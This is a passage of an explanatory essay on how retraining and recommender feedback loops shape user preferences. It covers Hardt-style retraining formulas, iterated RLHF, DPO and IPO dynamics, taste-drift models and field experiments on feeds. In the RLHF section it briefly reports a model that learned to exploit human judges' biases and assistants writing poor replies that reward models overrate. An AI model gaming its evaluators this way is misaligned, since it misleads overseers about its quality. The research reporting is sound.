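The deployed model's prediction is f. The feedback strength, β, is how much of what users express next is due to what the system does now. The stable signal, f*, has weight α and does not depend on the model. In Hardt's example of a video site, f* is a video's quality and f is the site's forecast of how long people will watch it. The site shows videos with high forecasts more prominently, so people watch them for longer.

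Retraining on squared error then gives

f(t+1) = (αf* + βf(t)) / (1 + δ)

where δ is a penalty on large predictions. Developers normally use such penalties to stop a model from reading too much into a small sample. Here the penalty weakens the feedback. For the slider, let the stable signal be 4, let α be 0.5, and start from a default of 8.

| Round | β = 0.5, δ = 0 | β = 0.8, δ = 0 | β = 0.8, δ = 0.3 |
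|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 6 | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 4.9 |
| Eventually | 4 | 10 | 4 |

Retraining corrects the company's bad first guess when feedback is moderate, but when feedback is strong, the default climbs to the top of the scale even though the stable signal is still 4. The weights in the strong-feedback column add up to 1.3, so users who liked a 4 and already had a 4 would ask for 5.2. If β were 1 or more and there were no penalty, the formula would never settle on a value.

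The penalty in the last column brings the default back to 4 only because of the value chosen for δ. The default settles at αf*/(1 + δ − β), which equals f* only when α/(1 + δ − β) is 1. With δ at 0.1 it would end at 6.7, and with δ at 0.5 it would end at 2.9. Hardt suggests δ = 2β to guarantee convergence, which in this example would give 1.1. A company could not tell which of these values was right without already knowing the answer.

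Retraining does recover the direction of the stable signal, which for most purposes means the order in which it ranks things. Suppose people want a warmth of 4 when they have had bad news and 2 when they need help with a spreadsheet. With β at 0.8 and no penalty, retraining leads to 10 and 5. Both numbers are too high, but the company still learns that people want twice as much warmth after bad news. Retraining recovers the direction at any feedback strength, given a suitable penalty. Hardt concludes that even if 90 percent of a click comes from a website's ranking and 10 percent from the quality of the item, repeated retraining will still end up ranking by quality.

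Correcting the error in direction may take a long time. If the company rescales its predictions to a fixed overall size each round, the error, measured by the tangent of half the angle, is guaranteed to fall only to β/(α + β) of its previous value per round. In the 90 percent example this fraction is 0.9, so cutting the error to a tenth could take 22 rounds, or almost two years of monthly retraining.

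Retraining can even get the order wrong if feedback is stronger in some situations than in others. Hardt's formula for this case divides each stable part by its own 1 + δ − β. If β is 0.5 after bad news and 0.8 for spreadsheets, with no penalty, retraining settles at 4 for bad news and 5 for spreadsheets, the reverse of the order people want. A penalty of 0.3 would restore the right order, at 2.5 and 2. Such differences in feedback are to be expected, because the experiments on choice suggest that people are easiest to influence where their preferences are weak.

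Fortunately a company can measure the feedback in just two rounds of retraining. In the second column of the table the default rose by 0.4 and then by 0.32. Each change is β/(1 + δ) times the one before, so

β = (1 + δ) × (second change / first change) = 0.32 / 0.4 = 0.8

The company can then subtract the feedback from what people expressed, which leaves 8.4 − 0.8 × 8 = 2. This is αf*, the stable signal multiplied by its weight. That 2 could be half of 4 or a quarter of 8, so the company still does not know how much warmth people want.

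The method fails if the default has stopped moving, because then there are no changes to compare. It also fails if the stable signal or the feedback strength varies between rounds, for example because the company has released a new model. And it requires precise measurements. If the last of the three averages were off by up to a tenth of a point in either direction, the estimate of β could fall anywhere between 0.55 and 1.05.

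### When taste moves too

For an assistant, the most doubtful assumption is that f* stays fixed. Hardt lets the stable signal change over time and shows that the outcome of retraining still stops depending on its starting point if the feedback is weak enough. But that result assumes the signal changes in the same way whatever the company deploys. If using a setting over time changes people's taste, the signal depends on what the company deploys.

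In the first column of the table, the default fell from 8 to 4. If living with the default of 8 moves people's taste a tenth of the way towards it, once, from 4 to 4.4, retraining settles at 4.4 instead. If the company had started with a default of 2, taste would have moved to 3.8 and retraining would have settled there. In both cases the company sees its default converge smoothly to what people really do want by then. But the company's first default partly shaped what they want, and more retraining on the same people will not remove that influence.

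If users' taste moves a tenth of the way toward the default in every round, the default runs 8, 6, 5.2, 4.9 and ends near 4.67. From a start of 2, it would end near 3.67. The two-step method also gives the wrong feedback strength, 0.4 instead of 0.5, because the first two changes are 2 and 0.8. The company would underestimate its influence because part of that influence had changed users' taste.

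Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, developed a general theory for populations with this kind of memory. In their theory, the population's response depends on both the deployed model and the population's current state, whereas in the original framework the same model always produces the same data. They give conditions under which retraining reaches an equilibrium, and show that this equilibrium lies near an optimal model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that the optimal model in this setting is the one with the lowest long-run loss if the company deploys it and leaves it in place. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj also study groups that respond to a new model at different speeds, as new and long-standing users of an assistant might.

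The drifting slider always settles, but it can settle at any value where taste and default agree, so its final value depends on where it started. If people's taste also drifted back a little towards 4 in every round, the slider could settle only at 4, and the first default would eventually stop mattering. The altered political opinions in the Swedish experiment mostly moved back within a week, which suggests that some preferences do drift back. It is unknown whether a taste for warmth does.

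*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models how a generative model and its user's preferences change each other. The model produces several candidates, the user picks one, and the company trains the next model on the picks. After each round, the user's preference moves slightly towards the model's average output. If the company trains only on the picks, the system can lock in to any single item that starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and the user's preference. If the company mixes in enough reference data from outside the loop, the system has a single equilibrium, regardless of where it started.

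One experiment tested this with image generators and simulated users. When the simulated user began with a preference for aeroplanes, the share of aeroplane images rose from about 10 percent to over 95 percent in 20 rounds. An initial preference for cats led to cats instead. When 90 percent of the training images came from a balanced reference set, the shares of all ten kinds of image stayed nearly equal.

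The experiment is weak evidence about changing preferences, however. The simulated preference moved 1 percent of the remaining distance each round, so it covered at most 18 percent of the total in 20 rounds. Most of the lock-in must have come from repeated selection, which would also happen with fixed tastes. The proof offers little practical reassurance either. For users as choosy as those in the experiment, it applies only if the model's own output makes up no more than about one ten-billionth of the training data. In the experiment, that share was a tenth. Wei and colleagues describe their bound as conservative.

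A developer would also have trouble finding reference data, which have to come from people whose preferences its assistant has not influenced. There may be fewer such people every year.

### Training language models on people's choices

Companies use human preferences to train assistants as well as to set their defaults. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they will prefer. The company then trains the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting version. In iterated RLHF, the improved assistant writes the next pairs for people to compare, so each version influences the data used to train the next.

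The convergence theorem is unlikely to apply here, because a tiny change in the reward model can greatly change the replies, and with them the next round of data. In theory, the best assistant under RLHF multiplies the starting probability of each reply by a number proportional to

exp(reward / penalty weight)

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a penalty weight of 0.0001. At the theoretical optimum for that weight, raising the reward of one reply by 0.001 would multiply its odds against any other reply by e^10, or about 22,000. Actual training stops well short of this optimum but moves towards it.

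*The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes such jumps as a general risk when the reward is slightly wrong. As an example, it cites an experiment in which a model trained with RLHF learned to exploit human judges' biases and so seemed better to them than it was.

Retraining loops may still behave well even without the theorem. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of RLHF on a small language model, with a larger reward model standing in for the human judges. The assistant's tendency to exploit errors in its reward model shrank from round to round but did not disappear, and most methods gained little after the third round. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. Farina and Perdomo's stable mixtures also rely on keeping old data. However, the stand-in judge's preferences stayed fixed, so the experiment cannot show what happens when human judges adapt to the assistant.

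Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) are more pessimistic in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. They show that an assistant can learn to write poor replies that the reward model overrates, and that retraining on feedback about those replies can reinforce the error. The standard method treats the reward model as fixed, so it doesn't account for how the assistant's replies will affect the reward model's next version. Adding a penalty that accounts for this effect prevented the collapse in small simulations and in a language model with about a billion parameters. This problem differs from platform steering, which causes trouble by exploiting an influence on people rather than by overlooking an influence on another model.

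Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) and identity preference optimisation (IPO), skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a company applies DPO or IPO repeatedly while human preferences stay fixed. The result depends on how far each update moves the model (s), what share of the compared replies comes from the current model (λ), and how closely the company ties each new version to the last one instead of to a fixed original (a).

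Take a case with only two replies, one warm and one cool, where 60 percent of people prefer the warm one. The assistant starts by giving each half the time. In IPO with s set to 1, the logarithm of the odds of a warm reply follows the rule

log-odds(t+1) = a × log-odds(t) + 0.1

If the company ties every version to the original (a = 0), the assistant gives the warm reply 52.5 percent of the time. At a = 0.9, the share of warm replies settles at 73 percent. If the company ties each version only to the one before (a = 1), the share passes 99 percent within 50 rounds and keeps rising. The 40 percent who prefer the cool reply then almost never see one, although nobody's taste has changed.

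Preferences can also run in a circle. People might prefer warm replies to blunt ones, blunt to formal, and formal to warm, because they judge each pair by a different quality. Let m be how far the share who prefer the winner in each pair exceeds one half. Chen and colleagues prove that the training never settles if

a² + m²s²λ²/3 > 1

unless it starts exactly at the balance point. The assistant keeps moving between the three styles, as if its users could not make up their minds.

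To check the theory, Chen and colleagues used human ratings of real replies from HelpSteer, a public dataset. They built 118 sets of four replies with circular preferences and 4,924 with a consistent order, then applied the IPO formula to each set 3,000 times. Stronger updates and closer ties to the previous version led to larger swings in the circular sets and more concentration in the consistent ones. The runs did not train a language model, and some of the circles probably arose because the researchers chose at random which quality to compare for each pair. But the preferences stayed constant in every run, so a company that saw its assistant swing between styles or narrow to one could not conclude from this that its users had changed.

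## What do models of recommendation predict about drifting tastes?

The drifting slider rested on the assumption that a user's taste moves a tenth of the way towards the default in every round. Other assumptions are just as easy to make, and some lead to very different results. Most work on them concerns recommender systems, the software that picks which videos, songs or posts to show each person. These systems learn from what people click on, and what they show may change what people click on next.

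Suppose a music site plays someone the same kind of song every day. She might come to love it or hate it, get bored, or stay as she was. Researchers have published models that predict each of these outcomes, and each prediction follows from the rule they chose for how taste responds to exposure.

### Tastes that settle, and tastes that swing

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, turned three findings from psychology into formulas. They describe a listener's taste as a list of numbers, π, with one number for each feature a song can have, and they describe each song, v, in the same way. For mere exposure, the rule is

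π(t+1) = π(t) + γ(v − π(t))

where γ is the share of the remaining distance that taste covers each time. Take a single feature, tempo, and let γ be 0.1. A listener whose taste is at 2 and who keeps hearing songs at 6 moves to 2.4, 2.76 and 3.08, and ends up at 6. The drifting slider used the same rule. It applies however much she disliked fast songs at first, which sits badly with the odour experiment, where unpleasant smells did not become more pleasant.

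Curmei and colleagues model hedonic adaptation, the tendency of feelings to return to their usual level, by replacing v with a fixed baseline. Taste then returns to the baseline whatever the site plays. If both rules apply with equal strength and the listener's baseline is 2, her taste settles halfway, at 4.

The third rule is for operant conditioning, in which people do more of what has rewarded them. Here taste responds to surprise, S, which is positive when a song turns out better than the listener's past ratings led her to expect:

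π(t+1) = π(t) + γ|S| (sign(S) · v − π(t))

If the site always plays its best guess at what she will like, her taste then moves in a cycle. The first songs are better than she expected, so her taste moves towards them and she likes the next ones more. Her expectations catch up, and the songs no longer surprise her. One slightly disappointing song then pushes her taste towards its opposite. Her ratings fall faster than her expectations, so every song disappoints her until she has almost no preferences left. Once her expectations have dropped far enough, another song can be better than she expects. Curmei and colleagues found no evidence of such swings in the psychological literature, and they did not test any of their rules on data from a real recommender.

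### Tastes that feed on themselves

In all three of those rules, taste stays within limits. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied rules under which it does not. In their simulations, a user's interest in an item, μ, rises by a small step δ when she clicks on it and falls by δ when she sees it and does not click. The probability of a click is

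P = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

so the average change in interest is δ(2P − 1). At an interest of 1 she clicks 73 percent of the time and gains 0.46δ on average. At −1 she loses as much. Zero is a tipping point, and if the site keeps showing the item, her interest eventually grows without limit in one direction or the other.

Jiang and colleagues call this strong degeneracy. They prove that it happens whenever the steps are limited in size and the average push away from the middle stays above some fixed amount once interest is far enough out. They also define weak degeneracy, in which interest passes every limit at some point but may come back. Weak degeneracy is much less worrying, because even a taste that tends to return to the middle will pass any limit after a long enough run of chance steps in one direction.

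The outcome depends on the sign of δ. If δ is negative, each click sates the user a little more, and her interest moves back towards zero under the same formula. Jiang and colleagues drew δ at random from a range centred on zero, so strong degeneracy should apply to only about half the items in their simulation.

Their simplest model shows the same dependence:

μ(t+1) = (1 + k)μ(t) + b

If b is 0 and k is 0.1, an interest of 1 grows to 1.1, then 1.21, then 1.33, and the growth keeps accelerating. If k is −0.1 instead, the interest shrinks to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.73. The mere exposure rule is an example of the second case, with k equal to −γ.

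Curmei and colleagues object that nobody develops unlimited interest in anything. Jiang and colleagues show in an appendix that their results also hold on a bounded scale, where interest approaches one end. This avoids unlimited interest, but the model still predicts that people's interests end up at the extremes.

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, add a more realistic recommender, which learns from a click on one item how much the user will like similar ones. It gives each item a score s and predicts that she will like it with probability σ(s), the same curve as P above. The true probability is a little more extreme:

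true probability = σ(s) + γ · a(s) · r(s), with r(s) = 2.33 · s · e^(−s²)

Here γ is how easily the user is influenced, and a(s) is the distance left to certainty, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.5 and a score of 1, the system predicts that the user will like the item 73 percent of the time, but she likes it 85 percent of the time. The system then raises its estimate, and her true preference rises again.

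Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this process never stabilizes. Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021) write in a summary, *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, that even a slight preference for a category can lead the system to recommend more and more of it. In the simulations, this happened to users who initially leaned towards a kind of content that made up only 0.1 percent of the catalogue.

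The proof does not show how fast preferences move, but the formula suggests that they soon slow down. At a score of 2, the system predicts 88.1 percent and the true figure is 88.6, so the gap has shrunk from almost twelve percentage points to half a point. Curmei and colleagues also doubt the direction of cause and effect in the formula, where the system's estimate directly changes what the user likes even though she sees only the recommendations based on it.

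### Moving towards what one already likes

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume biased assimilation. People move towards content they like and away from content they dislike, and they move further when they feel more strongly. If p is a listener's taste and q a song, the rule is

p(new) = p + η (p · q) q, rescaled to length 1

The product p · q is how much she likes the song, from −1 to 1, and η is how strongly she reacts.

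Suppose her taste is 0.6 for jazz and 0.8 for folk, and the site plays her a pure jazz song, (1, 0), with η at 0.5:

1. Her liking for the song is 0.6, so her taste for jazz rises by 0.5 × 0.6 to 0.9. Her taste for folk stays at 0.8.
2. The list (0.9, 0.8) has length 1.20. Dividing by that gives 0.75 for jazz and 0.66 for folk.
3. After a second play, the same steps give 0.86 and 0.51, and after a third 0.93 and 0.37.

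Each play divides the ratio of folk to jazz by 1 + η, here 1.5. The ratio starts at 1.33 and falls to 0.89, 0.59 and then 0.40. The table covers her and two listeners who start nearly indifferent to jazz.

| Plays of the jazz song | Liking, from 0.6 | Liking, from 0.1 | Liking, from −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.32 | −0.32 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.61 | −0.61 |
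| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | −0.99 |

The last two listeners hardly differed at first, but after hearing the same song ten times they were almost as far apart as possible. The rule never turns liking into disliking, or the reverse, so it polarises people who hear the same thing. In *On personal recommendations in social networks*, Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026) model confirmation bias differently, using a bell curve to relate a recommendation's influence to what people already believe. They too find that sending everyone the same recommendations can lead to either of two stable outcomes.

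Under Dean and Morgenstern's rule, tastes narrow instead when a site personalises its recommendations. Each person's taste converges on whichever song the site keeps playing, and people with similar tastes who get the same song lose their differences. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. The site's job also becomes almost trivial, because a listener will come to love any song she likes even slightly if the site keeps playing it. Her high ratings are then weak evidence that the site chose well for her.

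### What variety does

A recommender explores when it shows items other than its current best guess. In most of these models, exploration slows the drift in users' tastes but does not always prevent it.

Jiang and colleagues compared five ways for a recommendation system to choose from 100 items. Users' interests moved fastest when the system always picked the items that changed them most, and slowest when it chose at random. Adding a little noise to a system that knew the user's interests exactly sped up the drift, because the noise helped it find items that changed those interests faster. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift, but a steady supply of new items slowed it more, since an item can't change a user's interests much if they see it only a few times.

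*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) studies a learning algorithm that wrongly assumes a user's taste is fixed. In the model, the taste follows the exposure rule, with steps that shrink over time. Wherever the process settles, the algorithm's estimate matches the user's taste, so its predictions are accurate even though its assumption is wrong. But the algorithm helped produce that taste, much as a performatively stable model helps produce the data it is fitted to.

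The algorithm plays each item with a probability proportional to e^(a × estimated liking). A high a means it mostly plays its best guess, and a low a means it explores. For a simple case, suppose there are only two songs, at +1 and −1, and the listener's taste is y. Taste comes to rest where it equals the average song the site plays:

y = (e^(ay) − e^(−ay)) / (e^(ay) + e^(−ay))

If a is 1 or less, the only solution is y = 0. If a is 1.5, 0.86 and −0.86 are also solutions, and any initial lean, however small, sends a listener to one or the other. Lankireddy and colleagues prove in general that there is a single resting point when a is small enough. In a simulation with three items, three users with different starting tastes ended at the same point when a was 7 and at different points when it was 8.

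But when a is 0.8, every listener in the two-song example ends at 0, including one who started at 0.9 and was happy there. Under this rule, exploration prevents polarisation by pulling everyone towards the middle of the catalogue.

Dean and Morgenstern describe a more careful use of variety. If a site plays two songs equally often, one 30 degrees to one side of a listener's taste and the other 30 degrees to the other side, the sideways pushes cancel. Her taste stays close to where it began, provided she reacts less strongly over time. But the site has to know her original taste and have suitable songs on both sides of it.

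Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, come closer to an assistant with settings, because their user picks from a menu. The probability that she picks item i is

score(i) / sum of the scores of all items on the menu

Each score can depend on v, the share of her past picks that went to each item. The model does not specify the form of that dependence, so it can describe rabbit holes, boredom or passing phases. The longer her history, the less each new pick changes v. After 1,000 picks of the same item, she would need 1,000 picks of other items to bring its share down to half.

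Agarwal and Brown prove that no method can guarantee doing nearly as well as the best fixed way of drawing menus, even if the site knows exactly how a user's tastes respond, because the best plan may require an early commitment that the site cannot undo later. If every item keeps some minimum appeal, however, a site can do nearly as well as the best of the sufficiently varied plans, because it can still reach those plans whatever it has recommended before. The user's tastes may still change under these plans.

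A varied record is also weak evidence that a system has left users' tastes alone. Curmei and colleagues built a recommender that kept pushing users' tastes in the direction they had last moved. Under the exposure rule, those tastes moved in a cycle through the catalogue. The system achieved higher ratings and more variety than a standard recommender because it was designed to change what users liked.

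### When the user sets the slider

None of these papers models a warmth slider that the user controls, so what follows about Ruth is inference from their rules.

Under the exposure rule, a person's taste moves because of a gap between what she likes and what she gets. If Ruth always sets the slider exactly to her taste, her taste stays where it is, whether that is 2 or 9. Biased assimilation gives the same result. Dean and Morgenstern point out that an item identical to the listener's taste would leave it unchanged, but a catalogue may not contain one. A fine enough slider always has a setting that matches the user's taste.

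The protection depends on Ruth using the slider. Suppose her taste is 4, the default is 6 and she doesn't open the menu for a year. If her taste moves a tenth of the remaining way to the default each month, it will be 5.4 when she looks at the slider, and 6 will seem about right. A coarse menu has a similar effect even on people who use it. If the only options are More, Default and Less, users' tastes would drift towards the nearest of those three levels, a small-scale form of mode collapse.

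Control helps much less if tastes reinforce themselves. In Jiang and colleagues' simplest model, with k at 0.1 and a tipping point at 5, suppose Ruth always sets the slider to match her current interest. If her interest started at 6, it would rise to 6.1, 6.21 and 6.33, and reach 10 in the 17th round. If it started at 4, it would fall to 0, also in the 17th round. Her interest would reach these extremes through changes she wanted, without an algorithm choosing anything for her.

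The rule from Kalimeris and colleagues needs some adapting, because a slider leaves the system with less to estimate. It would still apply if Ruth always wanted slightly more warmth than she had. She would raise her slider quickly at first and then almost stop, much as she might if her standard of comparison were shifting. The surprise rule predicts that she would move the slider back and forth, and hedonic adaptation predicts that she would return it to its usual setting after any change.

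Ruth also has to explore the settings. If she only needs to discover her taste, trying every setting works well. Under the exposure rule, though, trying settings at random would pull her taste towards 5, the middle of the scale, so she would partly create the preference she was looking for. Agarwal and Brown's model suggests that a short trial would barely change her taste after a long history. If Ruth has read 5,000 replies at 7, another 50 at 3 make up only about 1 percent of her experience.

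A user could also watch for drift in her opinions and resist it. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models such a user. When she clicks on a recommended item, her next opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, the current opinions of people around her and the item. When she doesn't click, the average leaves out the item. Each time she finds that her opinion is too far from her original one, she cuts her probability of clicking by a fixed factor.

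If other people don't influence her, the model uses her own current opinion in place of theirs. Suppose her original opinion is 0, the site always recommends 1, and the weights are 40 percent for her original opinion, 30 percent for her current one and 30 percent for the recommended item. If she always clicks, her opinion settles at 0.43. If she then stops clicking, it falls to 0.18 and then 0.08 in the next two steps. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that when the recommendations and her neighbours' opinions are far enough from her original opinion, she eventually stops clicking and the recommendations no longer affect her directly.

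The strategy works because Ruth remembers what she wanted at the start and compares her current taste with it. In the example with the default of 6, her taste never moves more than 0.2 points in a month. If she would notice a change of one point, she could catch the drift after seven months by making this comparison, but she would never notice it if she only compared her taste with the month before.

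## Have recommender systems been found to change what people like?

The models make conflicting predictions about how exposure affects taste, and only experiments on real users can settle the question. Suppose a music site starts playing jazz to someone who rarely listens to it. She may hear more jazz simply because it is on, rate it higher, or look for it a month after the site has stopped offering it. Good evidence shows that recommendations change what people consume and how they rate it, but few researchers have tested for the third outcome, the only one that would suggest her taste has changed.

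### Ratings that follow the number on the screen

Many sites display a predicted rating beside each item, and users who see it tend to give a rating closer to it. Psychologists call this anchoring, because a number people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. Cosley and colleagues studied the effect in *Is seeing believing?* (2003). In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius and colleagues examined it in three laboratory experiments, two of which used television programmes.

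Anchoring makes a site's errors look smaller than they are. Suppose a viewer would give a programme 3 stars on her own, but the site predicts 4 and she enters 3.2. In Hardt's formula for retraining, that is a feedback strength of 0.2. The prediction was off by a whole star, but the site records an error of only 0.8.

Her 3.2 could mean that she enjoyed the programme more because she expected it to be good. Or she might have enjoyed it as much as she would have anyway, and used the number on the screen to choose between 3 stars and 4 when she was unsure. Neither explanation implies that she will want more programmes of that kind next week.

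A warmth slider gives Ruth an anchor, because she sees her current setting whenever she opens the menu to change it. A company could ask her to mark a level on a blank scale instead, to get an answer less influenced by that setting.

### Learning about films

Recommendations clearly change what people consume. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) lists earlier studies that found this on Google News, YouTube, Spotify and the furniture shop Wayfair, and reports a field experiment designed to find out why it happens.

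The experiment used MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but does not show them. For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them into groups of three with nearly equal predictions. In each group, they randomly chose one film that could appear among the eight "top picks" on the home page, one that could appear only in a survey showing its title and poster, and one that would appear in neither place. Because the assignment was random within each user's list, differences in taste between users could not affect the result.

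The analysis covers 1,006 users over about six months in 2021. In the sets of three films from which the site had shown at least one, users watched 1.2 percent of the films that appeared nowhere, 1.4 percent of those in the survey group and 3.2 percent of those in the recommendation group. (These figures are based on the paper's regression results. Its introduction measures the gain from a different baseline, which would make the last figure 3 percent.) Seeing a film's poster therefore had little effect, and most of the increase in viewing came from the recommendation itself.

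The survey also asked users how many stars they expected to give each film and how sure they were. On average, recommending a film did not bring their expectations closer to the site's prediction. It did so only for users who had been unsure, and even at the top of the uncertainty scale, the gap closed by only about a twentieth of a star. The true effect may be larger, because users who found a recommendation convincing often watched the film and so dropped out of this comparison. Recommendations also raised the chance that a user opened a film's details page from 1.2 to 5.7 percent.

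All of this is consistent with people learning which films suit them while their taste stays the same. In a company's records, though, such learning can look like a change in taste. Aridor and colleagues found that people are more likely to watch a film when they are surer how good it will be, and that watching one film makes them surer about similar ones. Someone who tries a western on the site's advice may then choose another western over an equally good musical because she is surer how good the western will be. After a year, her history could be full of westerns, as if watching them had made her like them more, even though her taste hasn't changed.

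### An hour of electronic music

Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, came closer to measuring taste itself. They recruited 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who did not often listen to electronic music. For the first four weeks, the researchers only logged what participants listened to. For the next four, participants heard a three-minute mix every weekday, an hour in total. Half heard a different genre each day, and the other half heard only trance. Four weeks after the mixes ended, the researchers questioned participants a last time.

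The main measure was a score from 0 to 5, based on whether participants would be open to an hour of electronic music once a month, once a fortnight, and so on up to every day. Among the 94 people in the analysis, scores were slightly higher at the end of the listening weeks than at the start (p = 0.05). A month later the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.16). Variety made no difference to openness. The paper's abstract refers to long-term impacts, but this result gives little support for them.

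It doesn't rule one out either. The median score was already 4 at the start, which left little room for a rise, and an hour of music is little exposure. The study also lacked a comparison group that heard no music, so even the small rise might have come from answering the same questions week after week.

The groups differed most clearly in curiosity. After each mix, participants could open a playlist of the full tracks, though they weren't paid to. In a typical session, 15 people in the varied group did so, compared with 9 in the trance group. Yet the varied group seems to have liked its mixes a little less than the trance group did (p = 0.10). A site choosing between the two kinds of mix for these listeners would therefore have chosen differently depending on whether it used clicks or ratings.

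Participants also learned what the genre contains. At the start, 79 percent of the varied group rejected the idea that electronic music mostly uses acoustic instruments. By the end, only about half did. The trance group, which had heard hardly any acoustic instruments, barely changed its view.

At the end of the study, participants also rated how open they had been before it began and how open they were now, on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings rose from 2.9 to 3.5. Their answers at the time had changed much less, although they were on a different scale. If people overestimate how much they have changed, a company that wants to know whether its assistant has altered Ruth's taste should ask her the same question on two dates rather than rely on her memory.

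### Feeds and political attitudes

The experiments with the largest samples are about political opinions on social media. An opinion about a party is different from a taste for a kind of post, but some of these experiments also recorded what users chose to look at.

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment during the 2020 US election that moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one, which lists the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Over three months, their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly.

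In a companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) kept the algorithm but changed what it favoured. They studied 23,377 users for three months and reduced the share of posts from people and pages with the user's own political leaning to 36 percent in the treatment group, compared with 54 percent in the control group. None of eight attitude measures changed detectably, and the sample was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

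Users' behaviour did change. They liked, shared or commented on fewer like-minded posts in total because they saw fewer, but they responded to a larger fraction of those they saw. A company trying to infer their tastes would conclude that interest in such posts had fallen or risen, depending on whether it looked at the total or the rate. Perhaps people valued these posts more once they were scarce. It is also possible that only the most appealing ones still reached the top of the feed, and that nobody's interest had changed.

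*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared balanced YouTube recommendations with slanted ones, in which three of the four suggested videos leaned the same way. People watched up to five videos in a single session, and the effect on their attitudes was limited. Experiments this short provide little evidence about what months of slanted suggestions would do.

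Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found an effect in a field experiment with 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their feed as it loaded. A language model scored each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. After three days with feeds unchanged, the extension spent a week moving posts with at least four of these features far down the feed for one group and adding more of them for another. Each group had its own control group.

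In an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, people who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. Both results were only just statistically significant. The researchers compare each to about three years of change in party hostility in American society, though they measured these effects only one day after the experiment ended. Anger and sadness also changed by about 4 or 5 points out of 100 while people were reading, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey.

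None of this would have shown up in the usual measures of a feed's success. Neither version of the feed significantly changed how often people visited X, how long they stayed, or how often they reposted and liked posts. Three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let its users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, which also shows posts from accounts they do not follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 24 percent had been using the chronological feed and 76 percent the algorithmic one, so the researchers could test the effects of switching in either direction.

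Turning the algorithm on made people's views on policy and current events more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Turning it off changed them by 0.02 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. That sample was about three times as large, so a small sample size cannot explain the missing effect. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

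The table gives the averages for all four groups at the end, in percent.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Considers the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
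| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

On the three opinion questions, only the people who stayed on the chronological feed differed from the rest. After seven weeks, answers were similar among people who had switched to the algorithmic feed, people who had switched away from it, and people who had used it throughout. This would be expected if the algorithm has most of its effect early and the effect lasts after people leave the feed.

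Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm's effect lasts partly because of the accounts people follow. They collected the lists of followed accounts from 2,387 participants. Turning the algorithm on led people to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of political activists, whose posts then also appeared in the chronological feed. If users who had newly switched to the algorithm had gone back to the chronological feed, they would have seen 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than users who had stayed on it. Turning the algorithm off did not lead people to unfollow any particular accounts, so users who leave it keep following some of the accounts it led them to.

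The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not prove it. The researchers did not observe anyone switching the algorithm on and later off, or assign anyone to keep or drop the accounts they followed. The last row of the table also does not quite fit the explanation, because long-standing users of the algorithm had the most time to collect conservative accounts but were hardly more likely than people on the chronological feed to follow one.

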